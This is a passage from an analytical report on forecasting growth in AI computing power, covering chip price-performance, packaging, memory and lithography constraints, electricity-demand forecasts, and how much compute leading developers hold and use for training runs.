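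Price-performance improved so quickly because spending shifted toward chips that offer more performance per dollar. Blackwell chips rose from 6 percent of spending in 2024 to 66 percent in 2025. Google's TPU v6e, which offers almost six times the performance per dollar of an H100, rose from less than 1 percent to nearly 5 percent. The H20, which offers a third of the H100's performance per dollar, fell from 10 percent to 3 percent as the United States stopped its export.

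New generations of chips make price-performance improve in spurts. Epoch AI found that it grew by only 6 percent per year from 2023 to mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. The average since 2023 was 49 percent per year, faster than the 30 percent in the rule. The difference may be partly due to the data. An older Epoch AI estimate used the release prices of eight-GPU servers, while the newer one weights all the chips in its database, including cheap TPUs, by how much buyers spent on them.

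The two most useful spending forecasts for 2027 are the WSTS forecast of 49 percent growth in logic sales and Nvidia's forecast of 70 percent growth in its own revenue. The table shows how much the computing power sold would grow under three assumptions about price-performance.

| Spending forecast for 2027 | Price-performance +6%, as in 2023 to mid-2024 | +30%, the usual rule | +67%, as in 2025 |
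|---|---|---|---|
| WSTS logic sales, +49% | 1.6-fold | 1.9-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Nvidia revenue, +70% | 1.8-fold | 2.2-fold | 2.8-fold |

The price-performance assumption affects the estimate more than the choice of forecast. Nvidia's growth rate gives 14 percent more new computing power than the WSTS rate, while the highest price-performance assumption gives 58 percent more than the lowest.

The WSTS row is probably too low, because logic includes many chips that have nothing to do with AI. If AI chips made up half of logic sales in 2026 and sales of the other half grew by 10 percent, AI chip sales would have to grow by 88 percent for the whole category to grow by 49 percent. The usual rule would then give 2.4-fold growth in computing power. Nvidia's forecast, by contrast, is too narrow to estimate the world total, since Nvidia may grow faster or slower than Google and Amazon. Fierce Network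 reports that Broadcom's chief executive has also talked about the company's AI revenue possibly doubling in 2027.

Buyers will switch to Rubin chips during 2027, which could bring another jump like the one in 2025. However, expensive memory could raise chip prices enough to reduce an average gain of 49 percent to about 30 percent, the figure in the usual rule. A reasonable central estimate is therefore 2.2-fold, but the result could be as high as 2.8-fold if buyers adopt Rubin quickly and prices stay low.

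Using sales of all chips instead of logic chips alone would give a much higher estimate. WSTS estimates that total chip sales grew by 127 percent in 2026, which the usual rule would convert into 2.27 × 1.3 ≈ 3.0-fold growth in computing power. Logic sales grew by 55 percent, which implies 2.0-fold growth. If companies sold 13 million H100e in 2025, the two methods give about 38 million and 26 million H100e for 2026. The difference is almost as large as all the computing power sold in 2025, and it comes mainly from higher memory prices.

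Epoch AI's trend of 2.5-fold growth lies between the two results, so for 2026 alone, total chip sales weren't clearly a worse guide than logic chip sales. The close match in 2026 was a coincidence. In 2025, total chip sales grew by only 25.6 percent, and the same calculation would have given 1.6-fold growth in computing power when the true figure was about 2.7-fold. A forecaster who relied on total chip sales would have concluded that computing power growth sped up sharply between 2025 and 2026, while Epoch AI found either steady growth or a slowdown.

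### What the H100-equivalent leaves out

The conversion to H100e compares chips' performance in 8-bit arithmetic, and other number formats can give different results. At 8 bits, the 541,000 B300s that Nvidia sold in the third quarter of 2025 count as 1.4 million H100e. On the measure that gives credit for 4-bit arithmetic, they would count as about 2.1 million. Epoch AI chose 8-bit numbers because it understands that major AI companies now use them widely to train and run models.

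Chip designers don't always publish comparable speeds. Epoch AI counts the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's main AI chip, as 0.26 H100s, based on a reported 8-bit speed. Using a reported 16-bit speed instead would make it about 0.35 H100s, a third more. For one of Huawei's chips, Epoch AI found no published 8-bit speed and assumed it was twice the 16-bit speed.

An even larger problem is that a chip's memory may not supply data fast enough to keep its processor busy. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) found that the peak 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years, while the amount of memory and the speed at which chips can read it have doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At these rates, processor speed grows about elevenfold in five years, but memory size and speed each grow less than threefold. A chip with ten times the peak speed of an older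 one may therefore do much less than ten times the work.

How busy a chip's processor stays depends on the task. When an AI model writes text, it produces one small piece at a time, and for each piece the chip has to read large parts of the model from memory, which can leave the processor waiting. Companies reduce this waiting by serving many users at once, so that the chip can use the same data for several calculations, but this takes more memory. In most training, the model processes a large amount of text together, which makes it easier to keep the processor busy. But large training runs also spread the model over many chips, and slow links between them can slow training.

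H100e does not account for memory, so an improved chip can look like a bad purchase. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and an H100 has 80, but both count as one H100e. The B300 has about 100 gigabytes more memory than the B200 and costs about 16 percent more. It is no faster with 8-bit numbers, so it provides fewer H100e per dollar, even though many buyers preferred it.

In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced its Inference Performance Index to deal with this problem. Inference means running a finished model. According to the index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, about 1.8 times the growth in 8-bit computing power. Forecasts in H100e could therefore greatly underestimate how many AI agents companies will be able to run.

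The index is less suitable for estimating training compute, which is measured by the arithmetic a chip performs. Forecasters usually start with peak speed and then adjust for utilisation, because chips spend some of their time waiting. But training and inference overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and the training process rewards the better ones, so a large part of the work is inference.

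New chips may also improve training less than their peak speeds imply. The think tank IFP estimates that advanced Hopper chips provide about 70 percent as much training performance per dollar as Blackwell, so Blackwell provides about 43 percent more. At the prices used above, the B200 offers 75 percent more peak 8-bit speed per dollar than the H100. IFP may have used different prices, but if its estimate is right, a forecast based on peak speeds would overstate the training gains from switching to Blackwell.

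## Checking sales forecasts against factory capacity

A sales forecast starts from what customers will spend. Forecasters can also estimate future computing power from what factories will be able to make. Rising prices affect this second estimate much less, so it is a useful check on sales forecasts in a year like 2026.

### The scarcest input

An AI chip needs processor dies cut from logic wafers, stacks of HBM, and packaging capacity to join the two. A processor without memory can't be sold, so the scarcest input sets the number of finished chips:

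number of chips = the smallest of (chips the logic wafers allow, chips the HBM allows, chips the packaging allows)

Suppose that in one quarter there are enough logic wafers for 4 million chips, enough packaging for 3 million and enough HBM for 2.5 million. Output is 2.5 million chips, and more packaging would not raise it. Twenty percent more HBM would raise output to 3 million, but any HBM beyond that would go unused until packaging capacity grew.

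The limit also depends on which chips the designers choose to make. Nvidia's B200 has 192 gigabytes of HBM and its B300 has 288, though both have the same 8-bit speed. If HBM were the only limit, Nvidia could sell a third fewer H100-equivalents after switching from the B200 to the B300.

### From packaging wafers to H100-equivalents

In CoWoS packaging, each chip's dies and HBM sit on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC makes many interposers on one wafer 300 millimetres across. Epoch AI uses the area of the dies and HBM stacks to estimate how many interposers fit on a wafer. Each HBM stack measures 11 by 11 millimetres.

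The B300 has two dies of roughly 26 by 33 millimetres and eight HBM stacks. With four stacks on either side of the dies, they take up about 55 by 52 millimetres together, so around 16 sets fit on a wafer. If 94 percent survive packaging, slightly below the 95 to 99 percent that Epoch AI assumes for simpler designs, one wafer yields 15 B300s. At 2.5 H100e per chip, that is about 38 H100e per wafer.

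Epoch AI puts TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers per month at the end of 2025 and 90,000 to 110,000 at the end of 2026. If capacity grows steadily between the midpoints of these ranges, TSMC can package about 1.02 million wafers in 2026. The four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 85 percent of the capacity in late 2025. With the same share, they would get 867,000 wafers in 2026, enough for about 33 million H100e if all of them were used for B300s.

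The true figure is probably lower. In 2025, the four designers used about 560,000 wafers, and companies sold about 13 million H100e, including a small share from other designers, which works out to only about 22 H100e per wafer. Many wafers carried older chips or H20s, whose speed is deliberately limited, and some chips were still in storage at the end of the year. At 22 H100e per wafer, packaging in 2026 would be enough for only 19 million H100e.

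Packaging capacity thus suggests 19 to 33 million H100e for 2026. The estimate from logic sales, 26 million, is in the middle of this range, while the estimate from total chip sales, 38 million, is well above it. TrendForce projected a higher packaging capacity of 120,000 to 130,000 wafers per month by the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*. That would raise the range to 22 to 38 million, so the estimate from total chip sales is plausible only if capacity is this high and every wafer is used for B300s.

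### How much of the supply AI chips already use

Epoch AI found that the four designers used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 percent of the advanced logic dies. It estimated how many chips each designer had made and how much of each input a chip needs, then divided the total use of each input by the world supply. It included unsold and unfinished chips because they had already used wafers and memory.

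| Input | How Epoch AI estimates supply | World supply in 2025 | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers (3 to 5 nanometres) | TSMC's revenue from these wafers, divided by their price and scaled up for other makers | about 3.8 million wafers | 10–12% |
| HBM | Memory makers' HBM revenue, divided by their market shares | $35 billion | 90% or more |
| CoWoS packaging | Analysts' estimates of year-end capacity, with steady growth in between | about 645,000 wafers | 87% to over 90% |

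The shares vary because Epoch AI has published two versions of the calculation, with different assumptions about inventories and about how long before a sale each input is used.

The scarcest input changed from packaging to memory within about a year. The four designers used 98 percent of CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025, but only 83 to 86 percent for the rest of 2025, as TSMC added capacity. Their share of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97 percent at the end of 2025, so a forecaster who checked only packaging would have missed the new limit.

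These shares are only a partly independent check on AI chip sales, because Epoch AI's chip counts come from its own sales estimates. They can still expose a large error. For example, if the estimated chips needed more HBM than the world produced, the sales estimates would be too high. JP Morgan's figures are fairly close to Epoch AI's. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's 187,000. For Google's chips in 2025, Epoch AI estimates 81,000 wafers, while JP Morgan counts 96,000 for Broadcom, which may include chips for other customers.

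If AI companies use 12 percent of advanced logic wafers and 90 percent of packaging, packaging limits the growth of AI chip production more than wafers do. The companies can double their wafer supply by taking another 12 percent from makers of phones and PCs, but they can't double their packaging supply until somebody builds more capacity.

AI companies can also afford to outbid phone makers. The four designers' logic wafers cost about $7 billion in 2025, while customers spent about $196 billion on AI chips. Doubling the price of the wafers would have added less than 4 percent to what customers spent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) therefore calls logic a softer constraint than packaging or memory.

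TSMC considers more than price when it decides who gets its wafers. According to Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, it has barely raised its prices and prefers to sell wafers to makers of server processors, whose demand grows more steadily. When Google asked for more wafers for 2026, TSMC could offer only 5 to 10 percent more, because Nvidia had ordered earlier.

HBM is an intermediate case, since memory makers can switch factory space to it from ordinary DRAM. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) calculate in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that a 25 percent fall in consumer device shipments would free memory equal to nearly 80 percent of the year's HBM demand, measured in bits. But because HBM needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit, the freed wafers would increase the HBM supply by only 20 to 27 percent. Memory makers also had little reason to switch in 2026, because ordinary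 DRAM had become about as profitable as HBM.

### Whether wafers have become the limit

Analysts disagreed in 2026 about which input was scarcest. Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argue that it was wafers made with TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Nvidia, Google and Amazon were moving their AI chips to this process at about the same time. SemiAnalysis expected AI products, including server processors and network chips, to take just under 60 percent of 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. TSMC couldn't quickly add capacity because it had run out of space in its cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where chipmaking machines stand.

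If these estimates are right, AI companies can't get many more 3-nanometre wafers by taking them from phones. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a quarter of the wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 would be enough for about 1.5 million extra TPUv7s, or 3.5 million H100e. Those chips would also need HBM and packaging.

According to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, also described wafers as the limit. He said cloud companies had arranged their power supplies years in advance and had told him that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck.

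Others thought HBM was still the tightest limit. Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to continue through 2027 and noted reports that customers had offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. Cortex Advisory thought HBM had replaced packaging as the limit, and expected the shortfall in CoWoS packaging capacity to narrow from about 20 percent to about 10 percent during 2026. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) described both 3-nanometre wafers and packaging as scarce, and forecast that the packaging shortage would ease slightly by 2027.

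These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC has no reason to build packaging capacity for processors it can't make. When suppliers plan their capacity around one another's in this way, several inputs run short together, and a small change in one can alter which is scarcest.

### The argument about lithography machines

Patel expects the limit to move to lithography machines by 2028 or 2029. The most advanced of these print circuits on wafers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. They cost $300 million to $400 million each, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. In an interview in March 2026, Patel estimated how much AI computing capacity they could support. He measured it in gigawatts, the electrical power that the chips draw:

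1. One gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips requires about 55,000 3-nanometre wafers, 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers.
2. Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
3. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, so it completes about 590,000 passes a year. Making one gigawatt of chips per year therefore takes about 3.5 machines.
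4. Chipmakers had 250 to 300 machines, and ASML was making about 70 a year, rising to about 100. That would bring the total to about 700 by the end of the decade, enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else.

This ceiling is roughly four times the approximately 52 gigawatts a year that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants by 2030. Patel later estimated that the world would add about 30 gigawatts of AI computing in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, the 2028 addition would require 245 machines, about half of those in use by then. Lithography would stop AI computing from growing faster that year only if making phones, PCs, ordinary servers and their memory required the other half.

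ASML also plans to expand faster than Patel assumed. In July, ASML (2026) announced that it would raise its capacity for standard EUV machines by 30 percent in 2027, from around 65 in 2026. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* forecasts 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028 if ASML expands by another 30 percent. In March, Patel thought that even a very aggressive expansion would bring output to only a little over 100 by the end of the decade.

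In August, Patel still considered 100 machines about right for 2030 (*Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*). He argued that ASML's suppliers, rather than ASML itself, limit production. Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, has a small and highly specialised workforce and had only recently accepted that it would need to supply enough mirrors for 100 machines a year.

The strongest reason to doubt that lithography will limit production for long is that the machines cost little compared with the computing they help produce. The EUV machines needed to make chips for a gigawatt of AI computing a year cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt itself costs about $50 billion. AI companies could pay several times the current price for the machines without much effect on their total costs. Patel agrees that this incentive will eventually increase production, but expects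 it to take years because each supplier waits for convincing orders from the company it sells to.

Patel's interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (no relation), suggested that chipmakers could also use older factories that don't need EUV machines. With 16-bit numbers, Nvidia's Blackwell chips are only about three times as fast as its A100 from 2020, which TSMC made with an older 7-nanometre process. Dylan Patel replied that the gap is larger in practice, because AI models run on many chips at once and moving data between chips slows them down. He said Blackwell runs some models about 20 times as fast as Hopper, the previous generation. But those two generations use similar manufacturing processes, so most of that gain came from better design and networking. Nvidia could also use some of those improvements in chips from older factories.

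### What equipment sales and expansion plans imply

Chipmakers have to buy machines before they can increase production, so equipment sales are an early sign of future supply. In July 2026, SEMI forecast that these sales would grow 23 percent that year, to $165.9 billion. Chip revenue was growing far faster. The research firm Omdia expected it to rise 94.1 percent in 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI bottlenecks set to continue until 2027, Omdia says* (2026), and WSTS later estimated 127 percent.

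Equipment sales and factory capacity can grow at different rates because new machines add to a large existing stock. If chipmakers have 275 EUV machines and ASML delivers 65 more, the stock grows by 24 percent. With deliveries of 85 and then 110 in the next two years, it grows by 25 and 26 percent. ASML has to increase its deliveries by about 30 percent a year to keep the stock growing at about the same rate. Capacity grows faster than the number of machines, however, because newer machines work faster.

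A new factory takes two to three years to build, according to Patel. ASML then ships each EUV machine in pieces and spends many months reassembling and testing it on site. Epoch AI assumes that another 10 to 16 weeks pass between finishing a logic wafer and shipping the AI chip. Machines delivered to an existing building in 2026 would therefore add to the supply of AI chips mostly in 2027. A factory that a company decided to build at the end of 2026 would add little before 2029.

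TSMC's target is to increase its 3-nanometre capacity by about 25 percent a year from 2022 to 2027, Focus Taiwan (2026) reports. For the next generation, 2-nanometre chips, the target is 70 percent a year from 2026 to 2028, or 2.9-fold in total. Focus Taiwan also reports that capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging, will grow by more than 80 percent a year through 2027, but TrendForce explains that this rate is an average that starts in 2022. According to Epoch AI's figures, CoWoS capacity grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 but only about 1.4-fold in 2026, so a forecaster shouldn't assume 80 percent growth for 2027.

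The 3-nanometre target allows a rough check on the forecast for 2027. If capacity grows by 25 percent and AI's share rises from 60 to 86 percent, AI companies get about 1.8 times as many wafers (1.25 × 86 ÷ 60). The earlier central estimate of 2.2-fold growth in computing power would then require each wafer to provide 23 percent more computing power, which seems achievable as buyers switch to Rubin. The high estimate of 2.8-fold growth would require 56 percent more per wafer.

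Nearly half of this increase in wafers is taken from other customers, and the rest comes from new capacity. Once AI uses 86 percent of 3-nanometre output, taking the remainder would increase its supply of these wafers by only 16 percent. AI companies could then start to displace phone makers from 2-nanometre production, but further growth would depend increasingly on new factories. The calculation is also sensitive to the assumed growth in capacity. Epoch AI's estimates imply that TSMC's shipments of 3-nanometre wafers grew by about 80 percent in 2025, far more than the average growth rate TSMC gives.

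Capacity forecasts change too. In December 2025, SEMI (2025) expected total equipment sales of $145 billion in 2026, and seven months later its forecast was 14 percent higher. WSTS raised its forecast of chip sales for the same year by 55 percent between December and June. SEMI's forecasts for 2027 changed more, especially for memory.

| Equipment for making wafers into chips | 2027 sales, forecast in December 2025 ($ billion) | 2027 sales, forecast in July 2026 ($ billion) | Change |
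|---|---|---|---|
| Logic and contract chipmaking | 75.2 | 92.1 | +22% |
| Memory (DRAM and flash) | 44.8 | 67.7 | +51% |
| Total, including other equipment | 135.2 | 175.3 | +30% |

TSMC's packaging plans have also proved too low. In May 2024, it planned to expand CoWoS capacity by more than 60 percent a year, which would have more than quadrupled the 2023 level by the end of 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC More Ambitious on CoWoS Capacity Expansion, Targeting 60% CAGR by 2026* (2024). The increase is about sevenfold in Epoch AI's figures. Packaging is much simpler than making wafers, so TSMC could respond to demand within two years. A forecast for 3-nanometre wafers or EUV machines is less likely to be that far off over the same period.

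### Chip supply as a check on electricity forecasts

Analysts can also use forecasts of chip production to check other forecasts that depend on chip supply. American power companies expect data centres to need much more electricity, and they are planning power plants and gas pipelines to supply it. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) examines whether the world would make enough AI chips to use that much power. The consultancy wrote it for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American environmental group.

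It first added up forecasts from grid operators and utilities covering 77 percent of the US power sector, using the low end of any range. By these forecasts, data centre demand would grow by 57 gigawatts from 2025 to 2030. It then estimated that each new AI chip would add about 1,500 watts of demand in 2025 and 1,750 by 2030, including cooling and other equipment. The forecasts therefore implied about 5.8 million new chips a year in the United States.

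The study started with the 3.85 million data centre GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel shipped worldwide in 2023, and assumed that shipments would grow by an average of 10.7 percent a year, reaching 7.9 million in 2030. At that rate, all the chips made from 2025 to 2030 would together use 63 gigawatts. The United States would need about 90 percent of those chips to match the electricity forecasts, but it accounted for less than half of world chip demand, so the study called the forecasts unrealistic.

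The weak point in London Economics' projection is its growth rate, which came from forecasts for the whole chip industry, such as Deloitte's expectation of 11 percent revenue growth in 2025. AI chips used only about a tenth of advanced logic wafers, so their production could grow much faster than the industry by taking wafers from other products. The starting figure also left out Google's and Amazon's own chips.

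The study's assumptions imply that new AI chips would add about 9 gigawatts of demand worldwide in 2026, while Patel estimates about 30. His figures for 2026 to 2028 total 150 gigawatts, more than twice the study's upper limit for six years. He puts the American share of new capacity at 70 percent, which would mean 105 gigawatts in the United States over those three years. Patel's figures for 2027 and 2028 are still forecasts, but even if they were double the true numbers, chip supply would not rule out the growth the utilities expected.

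The electricity forecasts could still be too high for other reasons. London Economics found that developers often request power for the same data centre in several places, and that most requests require little financial commitment. According to CIO Dive, Astrid Atkinson, who runs the grid software company Camus Energy, has said that utilities receive five to ten times as many requests as there will be data centres. The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, published a summary of the London Economics study, but no utility seems to have published a detailed rebuttal.

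Forecasts that are too high or too low can both cause problems. *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes how utilities in Washington State planned five nuclear plants for demand that never came. They finished only one, and some customers are still paying for the others. If utilities build too little because they underestimate chip production, new AI chips may sit unused until there is enough electricity to run them.

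## From chips sold to the largest possible training run

Only a small part of the computing power that chipmakers sell ends up in any one training run. By the end of 2025, companies had bought AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, of which about 16 million were probably running. OpenAI used about 1.7 million of those, mostly to serve users and run experiments. The largest run can therefore grow if chipmakers produce more chips, if one developer gets a bigger share of them, or if that developer puts more of its share into a single run.

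### How many chips are running

The stock of working chips follows from past sales:

operating stock = all chips ever sold − retired chips − chips not yet installed

Retiring old chips reduces the total stock of computing power only slightly while sales are growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites SemiAnalysis's view that five-year cloud contracts are typical, so owners probably keep most chips at least that long. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, chips more than five years old make up only 1 percent of computing power ever sold (1/2.5⁵), and chips more than three years old make up 6 percent. Retirement would matter much more if sales were constant. With a five-year chip life, the stock would then stop growing after five years, because new chips would only replace old ones.

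Chips waiting for installation require a bigger deduction. Nvidia may record a sale when a server manufacturer receives the chips, before any cloud company has them. The cloud company CoreWeave disclosed in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install hardware after delivery, and later that year it had cut this to weeks. Problems with a new product can cause longer delays. In early 2025, many buyers of Nvidia's GB200 systems reportedly waited months to use them because the racks overheated.

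If installation takes one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, or about 16 million H100e. If it takes two quarters, about 12 million were running, according to Epoch AI. A short delay has a large effect because sales are growing fast. At 2.5-fold growth per year, the stock grows by 26 percent in a quarter. If it grew by 20 percent a year, a one-quarter delay would reduce the operating stock by less than 5 percent.

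An average delay can also mislead, as Epoch AI points out. Suppose two-thirds of chips go into operation a year after purchase and the rest do so immediately. Companies had bought about 7 million H100e by the end of 2024 and 20 million by the end of 2025. A forecaster who applied a one-year delay to every chip would count 7 million in operation at the end of 2025. The true figure would be about 11 million, a third of the 20 million plus two-thirds of the 7 million.

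The percentage error in a sales forecast shrinks when past sales are added to estimate the total stock, because past sales are known. The estimates of new computing power in 2026 were 26 million H100e based on logic sales and 38 million based on total chip sales, a difference of 46 percent. Adding the 20 million sold earlier gives totals of 46 million and 58 million, a difference of 26 percent. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, which would bring the total to about 52 million by the end of 2026.

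### How much one developer has

The companies that own most AI chips are not always the ones that use them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use from cloud companies.

In May 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. The estimate is based on the power capacity of the data centres OpenAI used, which the company had disclosed as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

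Converting gigawatts into H100e requires knowing which chips use the power. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year resembled what Nvidia was selling at the time, after allowing for the installation delay. The main steps are:

1. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and network. A GB200 chip needs about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100e.
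2. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 148 chips of the H100's generation for every 100 newer Blackwell chips. Such a group provides 401 H100e (148 + 253) and draws about 424 kilowatts.
3. One megawatt therefore supports about 945 H100e, and 1,900 megawatts support about 1.8 million.

Epoch AI's full model also includes some older, less efficient chips and gives 1.74 million H100e, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The main uncertainty is whether OpenAI's gigawatt figures cover only computing equipment, as Epoch AI thinks. If they also include cooling and other building systems, OpenAI had just over 1 million H100e.

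OpenAI's spending provides a partly independent check on the estimate from electricity. The company reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Dividing its estimated spending rate at the end of the year by typical rental prices gives 1.64 million H100e, which is very close to the electricity estimate. For the end of 2024, the two methods agree less well, giving 506,000 and 384,000 H100e.

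Estimates for the other large developers depend on weaker evidence. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives the following figures for December 2025. The shares are based on an assumed worldwide total of 16 million H100e in operation.

| Developer | Computing power (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Share of world | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% | Its own figures for electrical capacity |
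| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% | Google's chips, and a rough split between its businesses |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% | An OpenAI memo to investors |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% | Meta's chips, and a guess that about half serve this lab |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% | Chip counts at two large sites |

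Together the five had about 6.1 million H100e, or 38 percent of the operating total. A two-quarter delay would reduce the world total to 12 million, but it would also reduce the estimates for Google and Meta, because those are based on chip purchases. If those two estimates fell in proportion, the five would have about 46 percent. Both shares support You's earlier judgment that the five probably had less than half. Much of the rest ran systems that choose advertisements and social media posts, smaller developers' language models, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

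These estimates can depend heavily on one document. The figure for Anthropic comes from OpenAI, which told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, almost three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. But Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and it uses many of Amazon's Trainium chips, which cost less. A count of chips at Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, makes the 1.4-gigawatt figure more plausible. The data centre held about 470,000 H100e that probably all served Anthropic, and Anthropic rented many other chips elsewhere.

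Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending on computing grew quickly in 2026. Anthropic reportedly planned to raise its spending from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. Epoch AI found in November that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter and that its spending was growing 4-fold per year, compared with 3-fold for OpenAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026.

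Growth in spending is only a rough guide to growth in computing power, because newer chips deliver more computing power per dollar, while rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30 percent between the start of 2026 and May. Dylan Patel estimated computing power directly in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to end 2026 with more than 5 gigawatts, up from 2 for OpenAI and less than 2 for Anthropic at the start of the year.

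### How developers divide their computing power

A developer uses some of its chips to run inference for users and others to test new designs in small experiments, generate data for later training, or train models that it never releases. The final training run, which produces the model that customers use, comes at the end of this work. It includes the initial training on a large collection of text and later stages such as reinforcement learning.

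Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development (R&D) in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference. Only about a tenth of the R&D spending went to final training runs for released models. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between R&D and inference.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, looked for the same pattern at two Chinese developers that had to disclose their research spending when they went public. They estimated the cost of each released model's final run from its training compute, a plausible utilisation rate and the hourly price of renting a chip.

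| Developer | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Three companies are a small sample, and MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model whose training cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. The figures also measure spending, not FLOP, and chips stand idle more often during experiments than during a carefully prepared final run. If experiments achieve half the utilisation of a final run, a final run that takes 10 percent of the spending performs 18 percent of the FLOP (10 ÷ (10 + 90 × 0.5)).

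Patel gives a similar split for leading developers, with about 50 percent of computing power going to research, 10 percent to developing the final model and 40 percent to inference. He expects the inference share to fall. Developers could earn more today by serving more customers, but he thinks they will prefer to invest in better models.

These shares are averages over a year, while a final run uses many chips for a few months. If a run uses 10 percent of a year's computing for research and development but lasts only 90 days, it occupies about 40 percent of the research and development chips during that time (0.10 × 365 ÷ 90).

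OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days in 2024. Those chips were 10 to 26 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of that year, and a larger share of what it had during the run. Patel says the initial training of Anthropic's Mythos model used less than 200 megawatts for about two months, which was at most a seventh of the 1.4 gigawatts that Anthropic reportedly had at the end of 2025.

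The power figure for Mythos allows a rough estimate of its training compute. Anthropic's chips averaged about 865 H100e per megawatt at the end of 2025, so 200 megawatts would support about 173,000 H100e. At 40 percent utilisation, they would perform about 3.6e26 FLOP in 60 days with 16-bit numbers, or twice that with 8-bit numbers. Both totals are close to the roughly 5e26 FLOP that Epoch AI gives for Grok 4, the largest training run in its published findings.

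A developer could do a much larger training run if it used all its chips. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e, running for 100 days under the same assumptions, would perform 6e27 FLOP, about 12 times as much as Grok 4's training. OpenAI would have to stop serving its customers and stop all other research for more than three months. No company is likely to do that, but the largest run could still grow considerably even if its developer got no new chips.

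Final training runs can also shrink while a company's spending on computing grows. GPT-5's final run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI had found that it could improve its models more cheaply through reinforcement learning and other late stages of training. Knowing how many chips OpenAI had would not have been enough to predict the size of GPT-5's final run.

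### The ceiling argument

If a developer's computing power grows faster than the world's, its share of the world total rises. That share can't exceed 100 percent, so the developer's growth must eventually slow to the world's rate, unless the world's growth speeds up.

The date depends on three numbers. Suppose a developer starts with a share s₀ of the world's computing power. Each year its own computing power is multiplied by d, and the world's by w. After t years its share is

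s = s₀ × (d ÷ w)^t

and the time it takes to reach a share s₁ is

t = ln(s₁ ÷ s₀) ÷ ln(d ÷ w).

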